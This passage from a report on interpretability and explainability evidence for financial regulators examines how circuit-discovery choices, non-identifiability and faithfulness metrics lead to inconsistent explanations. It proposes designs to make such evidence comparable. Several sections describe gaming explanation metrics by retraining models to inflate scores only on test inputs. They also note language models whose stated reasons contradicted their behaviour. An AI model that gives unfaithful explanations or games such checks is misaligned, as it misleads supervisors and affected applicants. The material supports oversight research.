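3. Run the model on both sentences and record the value that passes along each connection.
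4. Run the original sentence again, but give one connection its value from the corrupted sentence. Researchers call this ablation.
5. Measure how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, leave that connection ablated and move on to the next one. Otherwise, restore it and keep it in the circuit.
6. When every connection has had its turn, test whether the remaining ones can still produce the right answer.

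*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates the search for circuits. Faster programs estimate the effect of each ablation without running the model thousands of times.

Analysts can report different circuits just because they chose different thresholds. Suppose ablating connection A lowers the model's preference for "Mary" by 3.0, while ablating B lowers it by 0.4 and C by 0.1. An analyst with a threshold of 0.2 reports a circuit of A and B, while one with a threshold of 0.5 reports only A.

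The order of testing can matter too. If two connections carry the same information, ablating the first one changes nothing, so the analyst drops it. The second is then indispensable and stays in the circuit. Another analyst who starts with the second connection will keep the first, and so arrive at a different circuit that also works.

### The choices along the way

An ablation can be set up in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define it:

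| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Whole layers, attention heads or single neurons |
| What to ablate | A component's entire output, or one connection |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, random noise or the value from a corrupted sentence |
| Position in the text | Every word, or only certain words |
| Direction | Damage a run on the original sentence, or repair a run on the corrupted one |
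| What to alter | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, each study's method differed from all the others in at least one respect. An analyst also has to choose the example sentences, the search algorithm, the threshold and the metric for the change in output.

These choices greatly affect how good a circuit looks. The first paper to describe the circuit for the Mary and John task reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods, some scores were above 100% and others below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely.

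The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across sentences. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 for one sentence and 1 for another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, the second method also produced much higher scores.

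A lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing a circuit. The strict test keeps only the connections the search selected. The lenient test keeps every connection leaving any component that has at least one selected connection. For the same set of selected connections, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test, depending on the model. According to the paper, most earlier studies used some version of the lenient test.

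Some disagreements arise because analysts are answering different questions. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny model compiled from a known program. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text of the same length. An analyst who replaces that value with zero destroys the information and concludes that the connection belongs in the circuit, while an analyst who replaces it with the value from another text of the same length changes nothing and concludes that it doesn't.

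Earlier researchers had concluded from tests on this model that three search algorithms made mistakes. But the algorithms replaced values with those from other texts, while the "correct" circuit was based on replacing them with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement method for both, all three algorithms found the correct circuit. A supervisor could prevent this kind of disagreement by specifying, for example, whether the circuit should include the part of the model that makes it output a name at all, or only the part that determines which name.

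### One model and 15,840 specifications

A provider could use a circuit to support the description of a system's general logic in the AI Act's technical file. In August 2026, a researcher tested whether analysts who made different but defensible choices would file the same description, to measure how much such choices would matter to a regulator.

The researcher used AutoCircuit, a software library released by Miller and colleagues, to analyse GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The researcher varied seven choices, including the metric, the threshold, the type of corruption, the wording of the prompts and the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices). Every option came from published work, and the researcher fixed the plan in advance. The combinations produced 15,840 specifications, and 7,561 of them gave a usable result.

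A fixed program then converted each circuit into a structured statement for the technical file. The statement gave the circuit's size and the group of layers it mainly used. Two analysts with the same circuit would always file the same statement, so differences in writing style couldn't add to the disagreement.

This should have been a fairly easy case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents another toolkit, calls the task the most replicated in the field and uses it to check whether six search algorithms find the attention heads that researchers have already identified.

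The experiment used two measures of agreement:

Flip rate = pairs of specifications with different statements / all pairs

Modal share = specifications that give the most common statement / all specifications

Suppose ten specifications produce three statements, with five giving the first, three the second and two the third. Of the 45 possible pairs, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 match and 31 differ, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 0.689. The modal share is 5/10, or 0.5. If the ten had split evenly between two statements, the modal share would still be 0.5, but the flip rate would be 25/45, or 0.556. The modal share depends only on how common the leading statement is, while the flip rate also depends on how the rest are divided.

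In the experiment, two specifications picked at random would disagree 73.2% of the time (the flip rate). The most common statement was produced by 41.1% of specifications (the modal share) and conflicted with the rest. The two most common statements contradicted each other.

A regulator might hope to solve this by standardising one choice. The researcher tested that by comparing only specifications that shared a particular setting:

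| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---:|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corruption | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The metric had the largest effect, but most pairs still disagreed when the researcher held it constant. An analyst's easiest check, repeating the search with a different random seed, would reveal almost none of the disagreement.

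The flip rate doesn't measure how likely two real analysts are to disagree, because the experiment gave each specification the same weight, whereas real analysts tend to use default settings or copy a well-known paper. Two analysts trained in the same place might agree nearly every time, but this would only show that they had learned the same habits. A firm that wanted a particular answer could still find a defensible specification that produced it.

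### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Their size resulted from the rule for which connections to keep and wasn't itself one of the seven choices. The statements mentioned size, so many of them differed simply because one circuit was much larger than another.

When the researcher removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, a much larger reduction than fixing any of the seven choices achieved. The analysts would still name different layers as the main location of the behaviour in more than a quarter of these pairs.

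The average hides a large difference between small and large circuits. With size left in the statements, the flip rate for circuits of the same size was almost identical, at 27.5%. The results for some of the sizes were:

| Connections in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
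| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

All circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same statement, which lowers the average rate of disagreement. Without them, about 45% of same-size pairs disagree. The agreement among the largest circuits isn't very informative, because a circuit with 10,000 connections includes almost a third of the model.

The last column gives the results for the same number of connections picked at random. Across all sizes, these random circuits had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the real searches were more consistent than chance overall. But the real circuits were more consistent only up to 200 connections, and from 500 to 2,000 the random ones agreed more often. This doesn't mean the searches were worse than random at those sizes, because a random selection of 1,000 connections touches every component in the model and so always leads to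 the same statement.

Size also affects how different the circuits themselves look. Researchers often compare circuits with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The median index for pairs of circuits in the experiment was only 4%. But if one circuit has 10 connections and another has 10,000, the index can't exceed 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The 4% figure therefore overstates how often the searches found truly different parts of the model.

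The results have other limits. The experiment discarded 52.3% of specifications, and did so unevenly, which gave some metrics more influence on the result than others. One of the library's seven documented search objectives didn't run on this task. The flip rate also isn't necessarily a lower bound, though the researcher calls it one because the library doesn't include every method in the literature. Extra methods could have supported the most common statement and lowered the rate.

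The experiment's most important limit is that it covered one small model and one task. When the study appeared, the researcher had planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, and had defined what would count as success or failure, but had not yet run it.

### Whether there is a single right circuit

More data should help if analysts disagree because they have too few examples, but not if the model has several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well. Researchers call this second problem non-identifiability, because even unlimited evidence wouldn't identify one correct answer.

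The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation. Makou and colleagues describe one such experiment, on networks trained to compute logical functions. The researchers found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several interpretations of the same circuit, and more than one algorithm that matched the same network's internal workings. The number of valid explanations rose sharply as the networks grew.

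The two problems are harder to separate in language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model. They used the same method on 100 new samples drawn from the original examples. The average Jaccard index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, giving an index of 0.799, which fits the small effect of wording in the August experiment.

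Changing the method caused much larger differences. The table below shows two comparisons from the instruction-trained version of Llama. The number of shared connections follows from the circuits' sizes and Jaccard index:

| | Predicting a later year | Mary and John task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Connections in the two circuits | 10 and 28 | 6 and 9 |
| Connections they share | 3 | 1 |
| Jaccard index | 0.086 | 0.071 |
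| Examples where each circuit's answer differs from the model's | 20% and 19% | 69% and 69% |

In the first task, the model had to complete a phrase with a year later than the one in the prompt. Two analysts could have submitted almost entirely different circuits, and a supervisor comparing their error rates would have had no reason to prefer either. The second comparison is weaker evidence of rival explanations because both circuits were poor, and a circuit that gives a different answer from the model in 69% of cases doesn't explain much.

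Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, the effect varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. Faster estimation methods added noise, often pushing the standard deviation above the average. Better estimates would remove that noise, but an analyst would still have to decide how to summarise a connection that matters for some sentences and not for others.

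Results were also less stable for the Llama models than for GPT-2 small. Two model sizes can't establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect analysts to agree more often about the far larger models banks are likely to license.

Méloux and colleagues don't claim to have proved non-identifiability in these models. It would produce unstable results, but so would small samples and rough estimates. The conference paper *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when different circuits can do the same job. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should disclose the assumptions their causal claims depend on. Readers would then at least know what has to be true for the reported circuit to be the right one.

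### Different circuits, one mechanism

Makou and colleagues argue, more reassuringly, that different circuits can be partial views of one mechanism, much as two people might describe the same journey by naming different streets. If so, two analysts who filed different circuits wouldn't really disagree about how the model works.

The researchers tested this with a simple copying task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, followed by other words and then A B C again, and has to predict D. The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were. They used ACDC on five Pythia models, with four levels of word frequency and a mixed control group, and ran each search three times with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

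The searches often selected different connections even when only the sample of words changed. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches at the same word frequency. However, each circuit worked almost equally well on the words used to find the others.

ACDC also found different circuits for rare and common words, but the largest model seems to copy both in a similar way. Makou and colleagues started with the connections found at every word frequency, then added those found at only one. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points at the frequency where ACDC had found them and by 73 points at the others. If the model had used a separate mechanism for rare words, the extra connections should have helped much less with common ones.

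Two further tests supported the same conclusion. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy. The researchers also swapped the model's internal states between runs on rare words and runs on common ones. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time.

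Makou and colleagues tested whether the method can detect separate mechanisms or always finds just one. They trained small models to copy an answer from the text after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In the six models where they had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in models built to have them.

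The August experiment includes a reply. If different circuits carried out the same mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but much of this could be coincidence. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of examples even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

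A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The circuits' kappa was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. The researcher concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

Makou and colleagues reported that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models. Given the circuits' accuracy, unrelated mistakes would have produced agreement of roughly 79–92%, so the raw agreement adds little to their case. Their other tests are more persuasive because they involved changing the model and observing what happened.

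The low kappa is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it appears. A third of the circuits in the August experiment had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names. They were barely performing the task, rather than performing it in a different way. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, but ablation can disturb a model in ways that have little to do with its mechanism, and a few unrelated errors would be enough to keep kappa low.

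The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues mostly used one algorithm and one type of ablation, and checked that their circuits worked. The August experiment covered a much wider range of methods and kept many circuits that didn't work well. Careful analysts may well find interchangeable circuits when their methods are similar, but not when their methods are very different. One way to test this would be to take the accurate circuits from the August experiment and check whether connections found with one method improve the circuits found with another.

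Even if Makou and colleagues are right, a supervisor could receive contradictory files. One analyst might report that the behaviour depends mainly on the early layers and another that it depends on the late ones, because each search kept a different set of interchangeable connections. Makou and colleagues warn against treating a single circuit as proof of the underlying mechanism. Two analysts could also name the same component while describing different computations. Makou and colleagues cite research on the Mary and John task in which the same attention head kept its general role but carried different signals depending on how the sentence was written.

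## How explanation metrics fail when firms are judged by them

Honest analysts can explain the same model differently. If a supervisor judged firms by an explanation metric, each firm would also have a reason to file whichever explanation scored best. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people try to raise it.

A bank could raise a faithfulness score without understanding its model any better by changing the test, the explanation or the model:

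| What the bank changes | How the score rises | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| The test | It picks favourable settings from a range of defensible ones | Freedom to choose the settings |
| The explanation | It designs the explanation method to maximise the metric | Knowledge of the metric |
| The model | It changes how the model behaves on test inputs but not on real applicants | Knowledge of the metric and control of the model |

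A regulator could take away the bank's choice of test by prescribing every setting. But the bank would then know exactly what to aim for, which could make it easier to fit the explanation or the model to the metric.

All three kinds of inflation are more likely when the bank runs the test, picks the settings and gains from a high score, and when no later outcome would expose a misleading one. Under the AI Act, providers of credit-scoring systems will define their own metrics and check their own compliance. The reward for a high score is still small, because none of the main regimes sets a minimum score. The lack of a later outcome may be the most serious problem, because an inflated faithfulness score doesn't cause defaults or losses that would expose it.

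### Choosing favourable settings

To score an explanation of an image classifier, an analyst removes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model loses confidence. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) collected common options for three of this test's settings: how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the explanation's values. The options gave 18 combinations, all defensible.

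They then looked for the combination that most favoured each of three explanation methods. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three come first (lower scores are better):

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

A firm could have presented any of these methods as the most faithful and cited published research to support its settings. It would have had less freedom on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where Saliency scored best whichever method the researchers tried to favour.

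A bank with no favourite method can also gain by trying many settings and reporting only the best result to its supervisor. If 18 independent scores come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest will average about 0.68. Scores from real settings are related, so the gain would usually be smaller.

The metric itself is also a choice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common metric can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In this invented case, a model gives an applicant a 0.80 probability of refusal:

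| Reason given | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Probability with only it | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 0.35 | **0.45** | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Credit history | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | **0.05** |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that both metrics could be right. "Income was the reason" could mean that the refusal depended on income, or that low income was enough for a refusal, and a general duty to be faithful doesn't specify which. Until a regulator specifies one, the bank can choose the meaning that suits it.

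Banks can also choose among models. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) used automated searches to find accurate models with a particular SHAP result. For each of 23 datasets, they took the most important input in a baseline model and looked for more accurate models that ranked it below the top three. An hour's search found none for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model ranked the input below the top three. A longer, targeted search failed for 20 of 92 inputs.

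An input is easiest to make unimportant when other inputs contain the same information. For example, a lender might replace income with rent and lose little accuracy. The SHAP values would be accurate for the new model, but a supervisor who saw only that model wouldn't know that equally good models relied on income. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

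### Fitting the explanation to the metric

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure an explanation's quality, a computer could search for the explanation with the best score, and nobody would need LIME or SHAP. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, built such a search and tested it on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The search's explanations averaged 0.74 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.68 for LIME and 0.61 for SHAP.

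Zhou and Shah expected critics to call this gaming, but they found little sign that the explanations had got worse. They tested the search on four other metrics, and it came first on one and did reasonably well on two. The fourth was flawed, since random explanations scored best on it. They also planted telltale words in the reviews and retrained the model to rely on them. The search found these words about as well as LIME and SHAP did.

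Optimising for a metric can therefore produce a decent explanation, at least for one model of film reviews. The planted words are better evidence of this than the other metrics, because the search had no access to the list of planted words. It could calculate and improve its comprehensiveness score, and most of the other metrics also measure the effect of removing words.

A metric can also favour a bank's existing procedure. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons in a refusal letter. It uses a version of SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among several factors, then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues worked out a faithfulness metric that ranks possible letters in the same order as this procedure. If a regulator adopted that metric, every letter the procedure produced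 would get the best possible score for its length. A top score on the metric would confirm that the bank had followed its procedure, but not that the procedure finds the reasons an applicant should hear.

### Fitting the model to the metric

The largest increases come from changing the model. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, researchers inflated comprehensiveness and sufficiency while leaving the predictions and explanations for ordinary texts unchanged. These are the averages for three explanation methods and a random baseline, with sufficiency reversed so that higher is better:

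| | Film reviews | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gain in comprehensiveness | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gain in sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Combined score before | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Combined score after | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The combined score can't exceed 1, so the inflated results were close to perfect. For one method, comprehensiveness on the film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even explanations that highlighted words at random reached 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without inflation. On two of three other datasets, the predictions did change a little, and the models' F1 scores fell by up to 1.5 points.

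Both metrics test a model on texts with words missing, which it would rarely be given in use. Its behaviour on those texts can change without affecting real users, so neither customers nor ordinary accuracy tests would reveal that the scores were inflated. The researchers also used explanations that merely encoded the model's answer to get high scores on a newer pair of metrics, which were designed to detect such explanations.

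Later work suggests the problem is broader. Wickstrøm and colleagues reversed rankings of image explanations without changing the model, and Shanklin and colleagues traced disagreements between metrics to the vagueness of the term "faithful". Some researchers have begun to score explanations by whether they help someone predict the model's behaviour on realistic cases, which avoids the artificial texts.

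### The argument against post hoc explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think better metrics wouldn't solve the problem. They consider post hoc explanations of individual decisions where the two sides have opposed interests, such as when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to challenge the refusal. Their argument runs as follows:

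1. The bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest, even if it hides a fault.
2. An explanation can justify trust, or help the applicant act, only if it is correct.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can check the explanation against one.
4. Many explanation methods, settings, models and reference datasets are defensible, and they produce different explanations. The bank can choose the one it likes.
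5. To check an explanation, an examiner must be able to query the model. But an examiner who can do that can test its decisions directly and doesn't need the explanation.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are pointless in these disputes, or even harmful if they make an arbitrary decision look objective. Other research has shown that a model's owner can deliberately make such explanations misleading, but Bordt and colleagues don't rely on this, because choosing between reasonable methods already gives the bank enough freedom.

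Their experiments support the claim about freedom of choice. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in a German loan dataset. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision. In a third experiment, they trained one model properly and another on random labels. The properly trained model was 96% accurate, but its SHAP explanations were hard to distinguish from the other model's.

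An examiner can catch a false counterfactual by running the model, even if a decision has no single true reason. Bordt and colleagues accept that such checks are possible, but a bank could still choose among 100 true counterfactuals. It might mention income and leave out the applicant's postcode.

The law can narrow that choice. US lenders must give the principal reasons, so a letter that omitted the postcode could break the rules even if everything in it were true. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation's purpose can justify some metrics and rule out others, though it may leave several to choose from.

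The bank's incentives also depend on who receives the explanation. Bordt and colleagues say that a single explanation justifies trust only if the explainer expects to deal with the recipient again, since a false one would then harm the explainer later. An applicant may deal with the bank only once, but its supervisor deals with it repeatedly, which should make the bank more careful with the supervisor. However, German banks underestimated default risk despite having the same kind of relationship with their supervisors.

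### Simpler models, more access and direct tests

One reply is to use an inherently interpretable model, such as a scorecard. Bordt and colleagues expected most of their criticism not to apply to these models, but they knew of no research testing them when the parties have opposed interests. A scorecard leaves the bank fewer choices. The bank could still choose between two equally accurate scorecards, one that gives more points for income and one that gives more for rent, but the applicant would get a true account of the one it used.

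Another option is to give the examiner the code and training data. The examiner could then check that the bank had implemented its explanation method properly, try other settings and retrain the model. This would take many skilled staff, and Bordt and colleagues point out that it still wouldn't identify one correct explanation.

*ExpProof* (2025) responds to them with a method that keeps the model confidential. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The bank can prove that it used the same model for every applicant and computed each explanation with a method fixed in advance. The bank couldn't then switch methods for an awkward case, but someone would still have to choose the method.

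Examiners could also ignore explanations and test the model's behaviour, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. This works well for discrimination, because an examiner can run a set of applicants through the model and compare approval rates across groups. Bordt and colleagues leave open how many other legal questions an examiner could answer this way.

Direct tests are much less useful to applicants the bank refused. They can't query the model, and a statistic about approval rates wouldn't tell them what to change or correct. An examiner could run the tests for them and report that a higher income would have led to approval, but that report would also be a counterfactual explanation, though from someone without the bank's incentives. Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against letting the bank choose the explanation than against explaining the decision.

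### Metrics that are harder to inflate

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking explanation methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks, so that nobody can improve a method's rank by picking a favourable setting. This takes much more computation, and somebody has to decide which settings are reasonable. The ranks also compare methods only on the same task, so a supervisor couldn't use them to compare two banks' models.

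A more promising approach is to hide the test answers from whoever writes the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models make predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each would say about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two respects.

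The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If predictions are right 80% of the time without it and 84% with it, the score is 4/20, or 20%. All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

However, an average can hide serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five of the models making predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A bank's explanations could likewise get a good average score while misleading people about the few cases that matter most in a discrimination claim.

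*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens when people train a model to do well on this kind of test. The researchers edited prompts and measured whether a model's behaviour changed. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters. They then trained models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source and a different kind of test, so they had learned more than the original test.

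The results were weaker and more mixed when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations, which are closer to what a bank would file. They also cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint but only 2 points on more general questions. Neither their study nor Mayne and colleagues' involved a firm that stood to gain from a high score, so prediction tests haven't yet been used under the kind of pressure that distorted banks' risk estimates.

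The examiner would also have to choose the cases, preferably after the bank had filed its explanations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools that had helped auditors find behaviours researchers had deliberately trained into models. None of the tools improved predictions about behaviours that had arisen naturally. A firm that could choose between those two tests could report only the one in which its tool worked.

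## Ways to make explainability evidence comparable

Supervisors made capital models easier to compare by standardising what firms report, giving every firm the same cases and limiting how much a low risk estimate could reduce a firm's capital requirement. They could do something similar for AI explanations, although they would have no defaults or losses to check the results against. Each of the six designs below could partly make up for that lack, and a regulator could combine several of them.

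### A common reporting format

The least demanding design standardises only how firms describe their evidence and leaves each country's rules unchanged. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "risk manifest", a machine-readable file that accompanies an AI system. It would record the system's purpose, data, performance and limitations, and link them to rules such as the AI Act's risk tiers. Each regulator would apply its own thresholds to the same file. The closest precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which became a common requirement through a US executive order and government purchasing rules, without a treaty.

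Developers describe their models in very different ways. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model. It found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. More than 80% of the model cards contained nothing on interpretability.

The proposed manifest wouldn't help much with explanations as it stands, because its explainability field records only whether interpretability tools and human oversight are available. A bank could complete it by writing "SHAP available". A more useful version might look like this, with invented entries for two lenders:

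| Field | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | SHAP | SHAP |
| Comparison group | All applicants | Approved applicants |
| Metric | Comprehensiveness, removing 3 inputs | Comprehensiveness, removing 5 inputs |
| Score | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Who ran the test | The lender | An outside laboratory |

Lender 2 has the better score, but the other fields show that it removed more inputs, which usually lowers a model's confidence further, and used a different comparison group. The supervisor still couldn't tell whose explanations were better, but would know which settings to standardise before asking both lenders to repeat the test.

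A standard form can also contain false information. Wasi and colleagues point out that a cryptographic signature can prove that nobody changed a score after the firm signed it, but not that the firm tested a representative set of applicants. They want independent auditors to rerun the tests on the same data. Firms would also have to explain why they chose their metric, and could lose their certificate if the model's live performance drifted from the certified results.

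Scoring the documents automatically doesn't solve this. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether a developer had covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, but a detailed but false account would have received full marks. Their scorecard also has no item for interpretability, so a developer would lose no points for providing no evidence of it.

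A common format may be more useful if it covers a firm's argument as well as its numbers. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Each case consists of claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. They warn that without shared categories, one team's "robustness claim" may mean something different from another's. "Faithful" can also vary in meaning, so a lender would have to state which meaning it intended.

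Critics of common standards expect them to go out of date quickly and to favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Wasi and colleagues reply that small firms already struggle the most with incompatible regimes, and that a standards body could keep a stable core while each industry updates its own modules. This argument holds only if regulators accept the manifest in place of their existing forms. Otherwise, small lenders would have one more document to prepare.

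### Explaining the same reference models

A supervisor who wants to know which explanations are right could ask several firms to explain the same models, much as the Basel Committee and EIOPA ask firms to assess the same portfolios. Unlike the organisers of those exercises, the supervisor could build a known rule into some of the models and check the firms' explanations against it. Researchers already build in known rules by planting telltale words in film reviews or training small models to contain a known circuit.

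The following exercise for credit scoring, including all its figures, is invented for illustration. Six lenders receive three reference models, which they can run as often as they like but can't look inside:

- **A scorecard** adds up points for income, debt and credit history.
- **A network with a planted rule** almost always refuses an applicant if either the lender's own records or a credit bureau's show a missed payment. Income has a small effect.
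- **An ordinary network** learned from past lending decisions, and nobody knows exactly how it works.

For each model, the lenders explain the same 100 refusals, using the software and staff that prepare their real explanations. For each applicant, they file the main reason for the refusal, one change that would lead to approval, the method and its settings, and the comparison group. For the two models with a known mechanism, the organiser picks only applicants whose main reason is the same under any reasonable comparison group. Otherwise, the organiser might mark a lender wrong for using a different but reasonable comparison group.

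The lenders choose reasons from a fixed list, because free text is hard to mark consistently. Using language models to mark it wouldn't necessarily help. In an exercise that government AI institutes ran on AI agents, two language models' marks differed from human markers' in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute.

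The organiser then calculates two scores for the main reason:

Agreement = pairs of lenders that name the same reason / all pairs

Correctness = lenders that name the right reason / all lenders

Six lenders make 15 pairs. The results for one applicant per model might be:

| | Scorecard | Planted rule | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons named | Income 5, credit history 1 | Income 5, missed payments 1 | Income 3, debt 2, credit history 1 |
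| Agreement | 10/15 (67%) | 10/15 (67%) | 4/15 (27%) |
| Right answer | Income | Missed payments | Unknown |
| Correctness | 5/6 (83%) | 1/6 (17%) | Not available |

The lenders agree equally often about the first two models, but most are right about one and wrong about the other. Five lenders tested the model with the planted rule by removing one input at a time. They overlooked the missed payment because it appears in two records, and named income instead. A supervisor who measured only agreement would have questioned the one lender that was right.

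The organiser can check the suggested changes for all three models by applying them and rerunning the model. Suppose six lenders explain how an applicant could get approval from the ordinary network. Four suggest another 5,000 of income, one suggests repaying 3,000 of debt, and one suggests another 3,000 of income. The model approves the applicant after either of the first two changes but not after the third. Five of the lenders are therefore right, even though they don't all suggest the same change.

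In a second round, all the lenders use the same comparison group and settings. If five lenders now name income as the main reason for the ordinary network's refusal and one names debt, the share of pairs that agree rises from 27% to 67%. The number of disagreeing pairs falls from 11 to 5, so just over half of the disagreement came from the lenders' different choices of comparison group and settings.

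All six lenders explain the same decision to the same audience, so neither risk nor audience can justify a difference. The organiser could classify the results as follows:

| Result | Unwarranted? |
|---|---|
| Lenders suggest different changes, and each leads to approval | No, because all the statements are true |
| A lender's suggested change still leads to refusal | Yes |
| A lender misses the planted rule | Yes |
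| Lenders disagree in the first round but agree with common settings | Yes, because the difference came from their practice |
| Lenders still disagree about the ordinary network, and every statement that the organiser can check is true | Unclear, because the model may have more than one good explanation |
| A lender leaves out an awkward input, such as postcode, much more often than the others | Probably, if it happens with many applicants |

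The last result would matter most to a supervisor. A lender whose explanations regularly overlook postcode may be choosing convenient ones, since honest mistakes should favour different inputs for different applicants. Checking for this pattern is similar to checking whether banks' risk estimates are too low more often than too high.

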